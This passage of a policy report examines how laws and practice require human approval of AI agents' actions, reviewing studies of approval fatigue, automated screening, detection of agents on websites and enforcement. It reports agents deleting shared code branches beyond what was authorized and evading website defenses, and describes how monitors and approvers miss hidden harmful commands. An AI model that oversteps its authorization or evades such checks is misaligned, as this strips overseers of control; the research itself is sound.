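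China's Cyberspace Administration and two other agencies issued their Implementation Opinions on agents on May 8, 2026. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the Opinions distinguish decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorization and decisions that the agent may make alone. Users keep "the ultimate decision-making authority" even over the last group. The Opinions do not assign particular actions to these groups, and Geopolitechs notes that they leave open whether an agent may make payments, delete files or email customers by itself. They also provide for filing requirements, testing and product recalls in sensitive sectors.

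More detailed rules may follow. In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Sarah Zhao lists agents among the subjects of three regulatory developments in July 2026 and describes a shift from broad principles to operational rules.

Japan revised its AI Guidelines for Business in March 2026 to cover agents. According to the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026), the guidelines call for attention to "mechanisms that incorporate human judgment" and for giving agents only the permissions they need. They do not specify which actions need approval, whereas IMDA does. They are non-binding, but Clifford Chance's *Still No Fines, Still No Mandates* (2026) notes that following them may help a company if an AI incident leads to scrutiny of its directors.

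The differences are easiest to see with two actions, one that spends money and one that affects a person.

| Law or guidance | Agent buys a $4,000 dental chair | Agent rejects a job applicant |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Does not apply | A person must decide, unless an exception applies |
| AI Act Article 14 | Does not apply | Oversight, from December 2027 |
| US electronic-transactions law | No approval needed for a valid contract | Does not apply |
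| Singapore's framework | Recommends approval | Recommends approval |
| China's Implementation Opinions | Depends on the group of decisions it falls into | Depends on the group of decisions it falls into |
| Japan's guidelines | Recommend human judgment in some form | Recommend human judgment in some form |

### Weapons and medical care

Members of Congress have proposed several rules on human control of military AI, and the rules differ on whether a person must approve each use of force. The Senate Armed Services Committee included one in its draft of the annual defense bill, which it finished on June 10, 2026. The draft would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from existing Pentagon policy that has never been clearly defined, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able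 to supervise a weapon and intervene, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. A commander could meet these oversight requirements without approving each strike.

The draft is much stricter about nuclear weapons. It would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", with no option of approval. Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not ban AI from nuclear targeting.

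Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act takes an approach similar to approving a class of actions. According to The Debrief's *We Must Act Now*, an autonomous weapon under the Act could operate only within an area, a set of targets and a period fixed in advance. If it could not complete an engagement within those limits, it would have to stop until its operator and commander had reviewed the situation. The limits serve the same purpose as Terminal 3's payroll ceiling, but a mistake within them could kill someone.

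Gillibrand's bill would require a senior defense official to approve "high-consequence actions", including some uses of autonomous weapons, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*. Approval at that level is feasible for deploying a weapon, but probably too slow for individual shots. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may already move faster than people can check it.

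None of these provisions is law yet. The Center for American Progress urged Congress in October to put strong limits in the defense bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*), and lawmakers were still negotiating the bill in early December. Governments at a UN conference agreed in November to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

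State laws on health insurance are closer to true approval rules. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars insurers' AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Clauses 2 and 3 set similar requirements for the dentist.

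An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to personally review each denial based on medical necessity, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. The law does not require this review for approvals. This is a sensible way to limit the number of reviews, because an insurer has a financial reason to catch software that approves too much care, but much less reason to catch software that wrongly denies it.

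## How well human approval works in practice

Arizona's law works only if the medical director who reviews a denial notices when the software is wrong. Every approval rule similarly depends on the approver recognizing and stopping harmful actions. Long before anyone sold AI agents, researchers doubted that human reviewers would notice errors, and since 2025 several teams have measured how often people catch an agent's mistakes.

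### Automation bias and Green's critique

Automation bias is a problem even with good machines, since people tend to watch a system less closely once it has proved reliable. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating the routine part of a job leaves a person to supervise the machine but takes away the practice that person would need to step in when it fails.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee government software, such as programs that advise judges on whom to release before trial. Some, like the GDPR, restrict decisions made "solely" by software. Others demand more, such as a Washington State law that requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions based on facial recognition. The policies rarely cited evidence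 that oversight works, and most of the research Green reviewed suggested that people could not reliably do what the policies required.

Green also argued that such policies can do harm, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that a person has the final say, then blame that person when something goes wrong. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) makes a similar argument about agents. It quotes an OpenAI announcement telling users "you're always in control" and objects that this makes the user responsible. According to a summary from the Social Science Research Council, the same project's fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory found that overseers need to know what a system can do, see what it is doing, have real control over it and be able to act in time. An approval button gives overseers some control but does little to meet the other three needs.

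Green proposed instead that agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review the justification before using the algorithm. A legislator could ask the same of anyone who relies on human approvals to make an agent safe. Green's findings may not apply exactly to agents, because the officials in the study mostly judged individual cases with an algorithm's advice rather than answering an agent's requests all day.

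### What approval records show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of its permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone are little evidence of how well users review requests, because if one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them.

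As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval. Most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything, for example by allowing any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. They may read plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree about, including matters of taste.

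Since August 14, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which software checks each action and blocks the risky ones. The previous default, under which a person approved each action, now applies mainly to business customers who have not switched.

A survey of 203 developers suggests that people who carefully review an agent's code do not necessarily review its actions carefully before approving them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked how often developers approved seven types of action without close review, including running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. This difference could easily be due to chance.

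Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. This may be because careless approvers run into more problems. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures can injure people, also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types. All of these findings are self-reported, and the sample was not representative.

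Besides approving an agent's actions, the 17 experienced developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. A developer who does all of that can safely be a little careless with approvals, but only for mistakes that show up in the finished code, where a command that sends a password to a stranger may leave no trace.

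### Experiments on supervising agents

Anthropic ran the largest experiment, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

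Anthropic published this result while announcing that it would replace human approval with its own software, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not destroy anything they cared about. Someone guarding their own company's database would probably do better. But the bad commands were obvious, and the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

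In smaller experiments by university researchers, people did better, though still not well. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden fault in two. The instructions warned that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

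Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. An approver's confidence is therefore poor evidence that an action is safe. Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

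A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed the hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when the task came immediately after a visible failure, but in one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but the pattern suggests that a reviewer who sees hundreds of harmless requests between two harmful ones may miss the second.

Supervising an agent that browses the web is also difficult. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company run three tasks at once on Magentic-UI, an experimental agent. Users can edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and approve irreversible actions. Adding a pizza to a shopping cart went wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, while working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes went wrong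 in 10 of 12. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the supervision helped.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) provides the best evidence in favor of supervision. Dark patterns are designs that steer people into choices they did not intend, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. In the study, 22 people completed eight tasks alone and oversaw recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent on another eight, with one dark pattern in each task. People were more likely to avoid the dark pattern when overseeing the agent than when working alone for ten of the 16 patterns, equally likely for four, and less likely for two. For the pre-ticked box, 33% avoided it when working alone and 80% when overseeing the agent.

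The agent was responsible for some of this success. In a separate test without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the traps and paused to ask the user about the other five. Human judgment mattered most for those five, which supervisors avoided between 25% and 82% of the time, depending on the trap. Supervisors also reported noticing fewer dark patterns than people working alone, partly because they looked only at what the agent had selected.

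### When agents did damage

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent run everything without asking for approval. In 31, the user approved a request that did not explain what would happen to the files. A few cases involved both.

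In one of those 31 cases, the request showed a routine-looking command to run a setup script, but the harmful instructions were inside the script, where the user could not see them. This would still have satisfied a rule that requires approval of "each command". These reports cannot show how often approval prevents damage, since people seldom report a deletion they stopped.

Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that deleted shared copies of code because it misunderstood an instruction. In a version of the case that Anthropic adapted for publication, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development, and it also deleted branches stored on a shared server. The user had not specifically authorized that deletion. A drafter should therefore avoid wording that lets a general instruction count as approval. Clause 4 of the dental practice's rule avoids this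 by tying each approval to one order.

No one was there to approve the agents' actions during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so more careful review would have made no difference.

### An invented example

The starting figures in this example are invented. A company's agents take 200,000 actions a day, and its rule sends 2% of them, or 4,000, to human reviewers. At one minute each, the reviews take about 67 hours a day. On an average day, 20 of the agents' actions are harmful. The rule flags 90% of those, or 18, and the reviewers stop 70% of the flagged ones. This means 12.6 harmful actions are stopped and 7.4 go through.

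The table changes one input at a time. Two of the catch rates come from the experiments by Dissanayake and colleagues and by Anthropic.

| Change | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions that go through | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 7.4 | 67 |
| Rule flags all harmful actions | 14.0 | 6.0 | 67 |
| Rule flags half of them | 7.0 | 13.0 | 67 |
| Reviewers stop 95% of those flagged | 17.1 | 2.9 | 67 |
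| Reviewers stop 39% | 7.0 | 13.0 | 67 |
| Reviewers stop 13.6% | 2.4 | 17.6 | 67 |
| Agents attempt only 10 harmful actions | 6.3 | 3.7 | 67 |
| Each review takes three minutes | 12.6 | 7.4 | 200 |

The reviewers' catch rate matters most here, and longer reviews help only if they raise it. A proportional increase in the share of harmful actions the rule flags would help just as much as an equal one in the catch rate, because the two are multiplied together, but the rule already flags 90%. Flagging all of them would stop only 1.4 more harmful actions a day. The catch rate has much more room to improve even at 70%, and the experiments suggest that it could be far lower.

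Widening the rule can let more harmful actions through. Suppose the company flags 4% of actions instead of 2%, which raises the share of harmful actions flagged to 95%. If the extra work makes reviewers less attentive and their catch rate falls to 60%, they would spend 133 hours instead of 67 and stop 11.4 harmful actions instead of 12.6.

Staffing is a problem even with the original rule. The rule would require eight or nine people working eight-hour days, each answering about 480 requests a day, about two of them harmful. If they tired as quickly as Anthropic's testers, their catch rate would drop to around 5% within the first hour. Limiting each person to 50 requests a day would require 80 reviewers.

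To find out whether its reviewers are paying attention, the company would have to plant harmful requests, as Anthropic did, and count how many the reviewers refuse. It could not learn this from the approval rate.

### Fewer, clearer and slower decisions

Asking for approval less often could help tired reviewers, since Anthropic's testers did worse as a session went on. But even early in a session they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so the requests themselves would also have to improve.

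Well-timed checks can make supervision more efficient. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that weighs the time a check takes against the time a user would lose by finding an error late and redoing the work. They had 48 people supervise agents and repair their mistakes, sometimes checking at points calculated with the model and sometimes only at the end. Checking at the calculated points cut completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. However, the model minimizes time and assumes that the agent can redo a step. A drafter worried about payments or deletions would have to place checks before those actions, even where that slows the work.

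Asking people to approve a plan is another way to reduce the number of requests. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent in an experiment with 48 people on live websites. Plan-based strategies reduced problematic actions more than they improved people's ability to stop such actions once they appeared. Plans also leave out details. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level step. For example, a dentist who approves "pay the supplier" has not checked the account number the agent will use.

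Clearer displays have had mixed results. After their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people who used it to check finished answers found errors faster than with the old display, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier round, participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable. An approval request that explains the agent's reasoning well could therefore make approval less reliable.

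Showing people the exact change may work better. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of old and new code were less likely to approve four types of risky action without close review. Those developers may already have been more careful, but the finding is consistent with the setup script case, where the user saw a command but not its effect.

Making people stop and think has some support too. In an experiment with 303 people reported in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 8.6% noticed a problem with a compromised agent after a single notice at the start, 20% with a constant reminder and 25% with an alert that interrupted their work. The evidence for a compulsory delay is weaker. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, but part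 of the extra time presumably went into fixing it. None of these studies tested whether a forced wait improves decisions, and a reviewer could spend the wait looking at something else.

### Automated screening and second reviewers

Anthropic's auto mode uses software instead of a person to approve an agent's actions. A quick, deliberately strict filter checks each potentially risky action, and the model behind the filter reviews any action it flags more carefully. The screener is given the user's requests and the agent's attempted actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse cannot affect the decision. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

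The screener's results depend on the test. In Anthropic's first evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It usually identified the missed actions as dangerous but misclassified them as approved by the user. Later, the testing company Apollo Research attacked the system with invented cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the system.

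If the company in the invented example screened all 200,000 actions with these first error rates, it would stop 16.6 of the 20 harmful actions, compared with 12.6 for the human reviewers, and wrongly block about 800 harmless ones. Screening would take far less of the reviewers' time, although the agent would have to find another way to do the blocked harmless tasks. These figures may not hold, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models are becoming harder to monitor.

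Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The rate in auto mode would also look lower if the safety system flagged more harmless sessions there, even if auto mode were no safer.

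Anthropic's experiment suggests that having a person review the commands that software allows, a natural compromise, adds little for this kind of decision. The automated check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89% for the software alone. The testers refused a smaller share of the commands the software missed (5%) than of those it caught (15%), presumably because some dangerous commands are harder for anyone to recognize.

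The same problem would limit how much a second human reviewer helps. In the invented example, two reviewers who each caught 70% and made unrelated mistakes would together catch 91% of the flagged actions, and 3.6 harmful actions would go through instead of 7.4. If both saw the same misleading request, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the company would have doubled its review hours for a much smaller improvement. Half of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed already require an extra human review for high-risk changes, but none of the experiments measured whether it works. A second reviewer who checks something different, such as the order itself instead of the agent's summary, should catch more of what the first one misses than a reviewer who reads the same screen.

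Clause 2 of the dental practice's rule, which forbids software to approve on a person's behalf, might make a coding agent less safe if it replaced an automated check. The clause makes more sense for purchases, because software can recognize a command that erases a database but can't determine whether the dentist wants a new chair. A rule could let software block any action but require a person's approval when the decision depends on what that person wants or is legally responsible for. Even Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

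### Actions that someone can undo

Making actions reversible helps even when every reviewer misses the problem. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends reversible steps where possible, such as saving a draft before sending a message or moving a file to a recycle bin instead of erasing it. Claude Code's auto mode already applies this idea by letting the agent edit files within a project without a check, because programmers keep earlier versions and can restore them.

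Support for this remedy comes mostly from common sense rather than experiments. Developers like it, and when Wu and colleagues asked what would justify giving agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers mentioned limits, visibility or the ability to reverse actions. If the company in the example could undo half of the harmful actions that get through, 3.7 a day would do lasting damage instead of 7.4. But someone has to notice the damage while it can still be undone, and a secret that an agent has sent to a stranger cannot be taken back. Such actions need approval beforehand, because asking afterward is what *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls "notification rather than control".

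## Detecting violations and enforcing a restriction

An approval requirement protects people only if deployers leave it switched on, and a deployer who removes it saves time and may never hear from a regulator. Bans and licensing rules have the same problem. Suppose a state applies the dental practice's rule to every purchasing agent, and a ticket reseller has an agent buy $3,000 of concert tickets with nobody approving the order. Penalizing the reseller takes five steps:

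1. Someone notices that an agent bought the tickets.
2. An investigator links the agent to the reseller.
3. The authority shows that nobody approved the order.
4. Someone stops the agent from buying more.
5. The authority imposes a fine and collects it.

The ticket site can stop the agent on its own by closing the account, but a fine requires all four of the other steps to succeed. If each has an even chance of success, about 6% of violations end in a fine. A $10,000 fine would then cost the reseller an average of $625 per violation, which may be less than the profit on the tickets.

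How hard a violation is to prove depends on the rule. The sale of an unlicensed product is the easiest to prove, because the authority only has to check its own list of licensed products. Under a ban on long-term planning agents, the authority would have to show how a system chooses between plans, and experts could disagree about that. A missing approval is somewhere in between. If a reseller's agent buys tickets, the ticket site receives the same clicks and payment whether or not the reseller approved the purchase, so the evidence is in the reseller's own logs. The law can make a missing record a violation in itself, so that the authority doesn't have to prove that an approval never happened.

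| Setting | Noticing the agent | Linking it to someone | Proving a breach | Stopping it | Collecting a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer's public product | Easy | Easy | Fairly easy, as a regulator can test the product | Easy, as the developer controls access | Easy |
| Agents used only inside a laboratory | Hard for outsiders | Easy once someone knows of them | Depends on the laboratory's logs | Only the laboratory can do it quickly | Easy |
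| A business's own network | Often hard even for the business | Depends on whether the agent has its own login | Depends on the business's logs | Easy once someone finds the agent | Usually easy |
| An individual with an open-weight model | Only when it affects someone else | Hard | Usually requires the person's computer | Hard, as copies are easy to make | Hard if the person is poor or abroad |

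### How well websites recognize agents

When an agent acts on someone else's website, the site's operator has the best chance of noticing it. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested six web agents against common website defenses, including a file with instructions for bots to stay away, CAPTCHAs, and several tools from Cloudflare, a large web security company. Two agents, the open-source OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, got past every defense when they ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model. ChatGPT Agent solved a CAPTCHA that stopped most of the others, but got stuck at one of Cloudflare's checks. Another Cloudflare tool let in even simple scraping programs that identified themselves, because it blocks only traffic from known data centers and the researchers were using university internet addresses.

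Fayolle and colleagues could still distinguish all six agents from people and from one another by combining details a site can observe about the network connection, the request and the browser. Stealth modes often made agents easier to detect, partly because they changed browser settings in inconsistent ways. But all the human visits came from two computers, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method would mistake a person with an unusual setup for an agent.

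Behavior can also help distinguish agents from people. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test site. A classifier using typing, scrolling and mouse movements separated the agents from the students almost perfectly, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one of the seven agents. Some agents paste a whole field of text, while others type with only a few milliseconds between keys.

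Existing detectors may perform poorly partly because they sort visitors into only two categories, "human" and "bot". *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) found that such detectors classified 30% to 39% of AI agents as human, depending on the method. Adding a third category for AI agents closed this gap in detection.

These laboratory results probably overstate how well detection would work against someone trying to avoid it. When Wang and colleagues told the agents to type with keystrokes, Claude stopped filling in the whole field at once and pressed the keys one by one. It still typed much faster than any person, but a developer could easily add pauses.

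Even a good detector makes many mistakes on a busy site. Suppose a store gets a million visits a day, 20,000 of them from agents, and its detector catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. It would flag 19,000 agents and 9,800 people, so about a third of the flagged visitors would be human. The store might reasonably ask every flagged visitor to pass an extra check, but a regulator could not fine anyone on the basis of a flag alone.

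A fingerprint also identifies a product rather than its user. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) studies how to attribute web traffic to a particular agent, but thousands of people may use the same one. To find the ticket reseller, an investigator would need an account name, a payment card or an internet address. An agent on the reseller's computer uses the reseller's internet address, which makes the agent look more like a person but also lets an investigator with a court order trace it through the internet provider. Fayolle and colleagues found that cloud versions of two agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, each connected through more than 30 networks. Those connections were consistent with residential proxies, which send traffic through other people's home internet, so tracing an address could lead to a stranger.

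### Agents that identify themselves

Detection would matter less if agents identified themselves. The oldest method is the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to a website, but any program can send a false one. Bot detection companies have begun to use a newer method, Web Bot Auth, in which an agent signs part of each request with its operator's secret cryptographic key. The operator publishes a matching key, which a website can use to check that the request came from whoever holds the secret one.

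A signature would help the authority link an agent to a company, but it wouldn't show whether a person had approved an order. A visitor without a signature could also still be an agent. Wang and colleagues point out that signature systems are voluntary and that some browsing agents don't identify themselves. A law could require signatures, but a reseller who already ignores the approval rule would presumably ignore that requirement too. The site could make every unsigned visitor prove they are human, though this would somewhat inconvenience its customers.

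Honest operators may also have reason to stay anonymous, since a site that can recognize an agent can block it. A drafter who wants agents to identify themselves might therefore have to limit when large sites may refuse them. That would intrude significantly on the sites, and legislators should decide on it openly rather than leave it to a technical standard.

A signature could also identify the individual user, but every site the agent visited could then track that person. For most purposes, the signature would only need to identify the provider, which could keep the user's name and disclose it under a court order. This doesn't work for someone who builds an agent at home, because that person is the provider.

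### Public products and the Amazon case

Of the four settings, a large developer's public product is the easiest to police. A regulator can buy a subscription, give the agent a payment card and see whether it makes a purchase without asking for approval. If it does, the company can correct every customer's agent with one update. Responsibility is less clear when the agent enters someone else's site without permission, which is the main issue in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity.

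The Assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026). Amazon also alleged that it could not distinguish Comet's activity from a person's. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's agents did not have permission to use the store, and Perplexity declined to use an identifier that would have let Amazon block them. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

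On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws. She barred its agents from Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order while Perplexity appealed, then threw the order out on August 4.

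The appeals court reasoned that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes," so the customer who used it, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). On September 10, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the agent (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

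The result depended on how the Assistant connects to Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. Only the customer's computer communicates with Amazon. The court left open whether a company would be liable if its agent were more autonomous or if its own servers contacted the site. OpenAI's Dots work from cloud computers, so the ruling may not protect OpenAI in the same way, even if a Dot buys the same item for the same customer.

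Amazon could still win on other grounds, such as breach of contract or other civil wrongs, because the ruling was preliminary and covers only the two anti-hacking laws. The court also noted that Amazon can regulate access through its terms of service for users. In comments published with McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves Perplexity's users, since Amazon might sue them instead. Suing thousands of its own customers would be expensive and unpopular, even if Amazon had a good case against each one.

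Drafters shouldn't count on anti-hacking law to keep agents off sites that forbid them. A statute can explicitly require the provider, the user or both to respect a site's refusal. A duty on providers is easier to enforce because there are far fewer providers than users, and providers control whether the agent identifies itself.

### Agents inside a laboratory

Websites can't recognize agents that never leave a laboratory, and the government may not know about them either. No federal agency knew in advance about the July attack on Hugging Face, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. Even the threat of long prison terms for building superintelligence may have little effect if nobody outside the laboratory can find out what it has built.

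The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, proposed by Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, would give the government some of this information (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests leading models before their release under agreements with developers. The bill would bar NIST from signing such an agreement unless the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much of the research behind the model AI systems had done. NIST could ask for figures the developer already keeps, an estimate of how much of the research AI did without human review, and the method behind that estimate. NIST would also have to test how well the model can do AI research by itself.

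The method matters because laboratories can describe the same work very differently. Suppose an AI system designs and runs 1,000 experiments, and a researcher reads a one-page summary of each hundred. One laboratory might report that a person reviewed all of the work, and another that AI did almost all of it without review. NIST could notice the difference if it saw the method, but it would need a standard definition to compare laboratories.

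The bill has no penalties and places no duty on a developer that declines to sign an agreement. It could discourage some developers from signing. The disclosures concern a model that NIST is about to test before release, so they might not include a research model that the developer never planned to release, unless it had helped build one that NIST tested.

The bill would therefore help the government measure automated AI research, but not enforce a limit on it. Enforcement would require inspectors who can see logs without the laboratory's consent, such as the government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act draft. Inspectors can still miss violations, especially if the laboratory chooses which logs to show them, so legislators should also protect employees who report violations.

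### A business's own network

A business may not know which agents are running on its own network. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) explains that employees can activate agents, vendors can deploy them, and other companies' software can contain them. An agent's activity may also look like an employee's. If an accountant gives a personal agent the password to the company's accounting system, the records will show only the accountant.

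The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler introduced in September 2026, would direct NIST to write standards for finding and controlling AI agents. The standards would cover how to verify who built and operates each agent, detect when one exceeds its limits and revoke its access. They would also cover tamper-proof logs and a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents", according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*.

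For the restaurant chain's payroll agent, an inventory entry might list the startup that built it, the manager responsible for it and the bank account it can use. Giving the agent its own login would let the chain see which payments it made and cut off its access without locking out the accountant. If the agent paid the wrong people, an authority enforcing an approval rule would need to know whether a manager had approved the payment, and a tamper-proof log would show this.

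However, an inventory includes only the agents a company can find. Asking employees to declare their agents misses the ones they want to hide. Monitoring the network finds more, but it also records a great deal about the employees. A personal agent that runs in its developer's cloud might connect to the company's network only through a login that appears to be the employee's own.

NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organizations. Federal contractors would have a stronger reason to follow them because the bill would make the safeguards part of how the government buys and uses agents. The sponsors present the inventory mainly as a way for organizations to protect themselves, so a drafter who wants regulators to use it should explicitly authorize them to inspect it.

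### One person with a downloaded model

Someone building an agent at home needs a model, a scaffold and a computer. The scaffold is the easiest to get, since some popular ones are free. More than 89,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had bookmarked one open-source scaffold, Browser Use, when Wang and colleagues tested it. Another, OpenClaw, runs on its user's own machine.

A computer's memory limits which models an agent can run on it. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per parameter, takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 would need about 200 gigabytes at the same compression, which requires expensive hardware or rented servers. Renting creates a business record that an investigator can ask for, but the drafters of a restriction would have to decide how long cloud companies must keep it.

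It is therefore easy to build some kind of agent from an open-weight model, but much harder to say how capable it would be. Fayolle and colleagues ran OpenClaw on Anthropic's models, so its success against website defenses is not direct evidence of how well an open-weight agent would do. Anthropic can suspend an account that misuses its models, but nobody can suspend a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. OpenClaw would probably do worse on a weaker model, which would help enforcement, but this advantage will shrink as open-weight models improve.

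If the ticket reseller used a homemade agent, the authority could not order an update from a developer or inspect a company's logs. It might have to search the reseller's computer for proof that nobody had approved the purchase, and the reseller could delete or alter the records first. An authority could do this for a serious fraud but not for every unapproved $300 purchase.

A more practical approach is to regulate the businesses that a homemade agent has to deal with. For example, the agent needs a bank or card company to spend money, and a law could require these companies to confirm large payments with a person, whatever software placed the order. The agent's operator could not remove this step because it would run on the bank's system. The confirmation would have to be something the agent can't supply, such as a face scan, since an agent with access to the operator's messages could read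 a code sent by text.

A rule requiring approval would not stop an agent that breaks into computers, because the agent would act without waiting for confirmation. Better security and ordinary criminal investigation would do more against that danger. A ban on building such agents at home would mostly help prosecutors after something had gone wrong, by giving them an offense that is easier to prove than the break-in.

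### Shutdown orders

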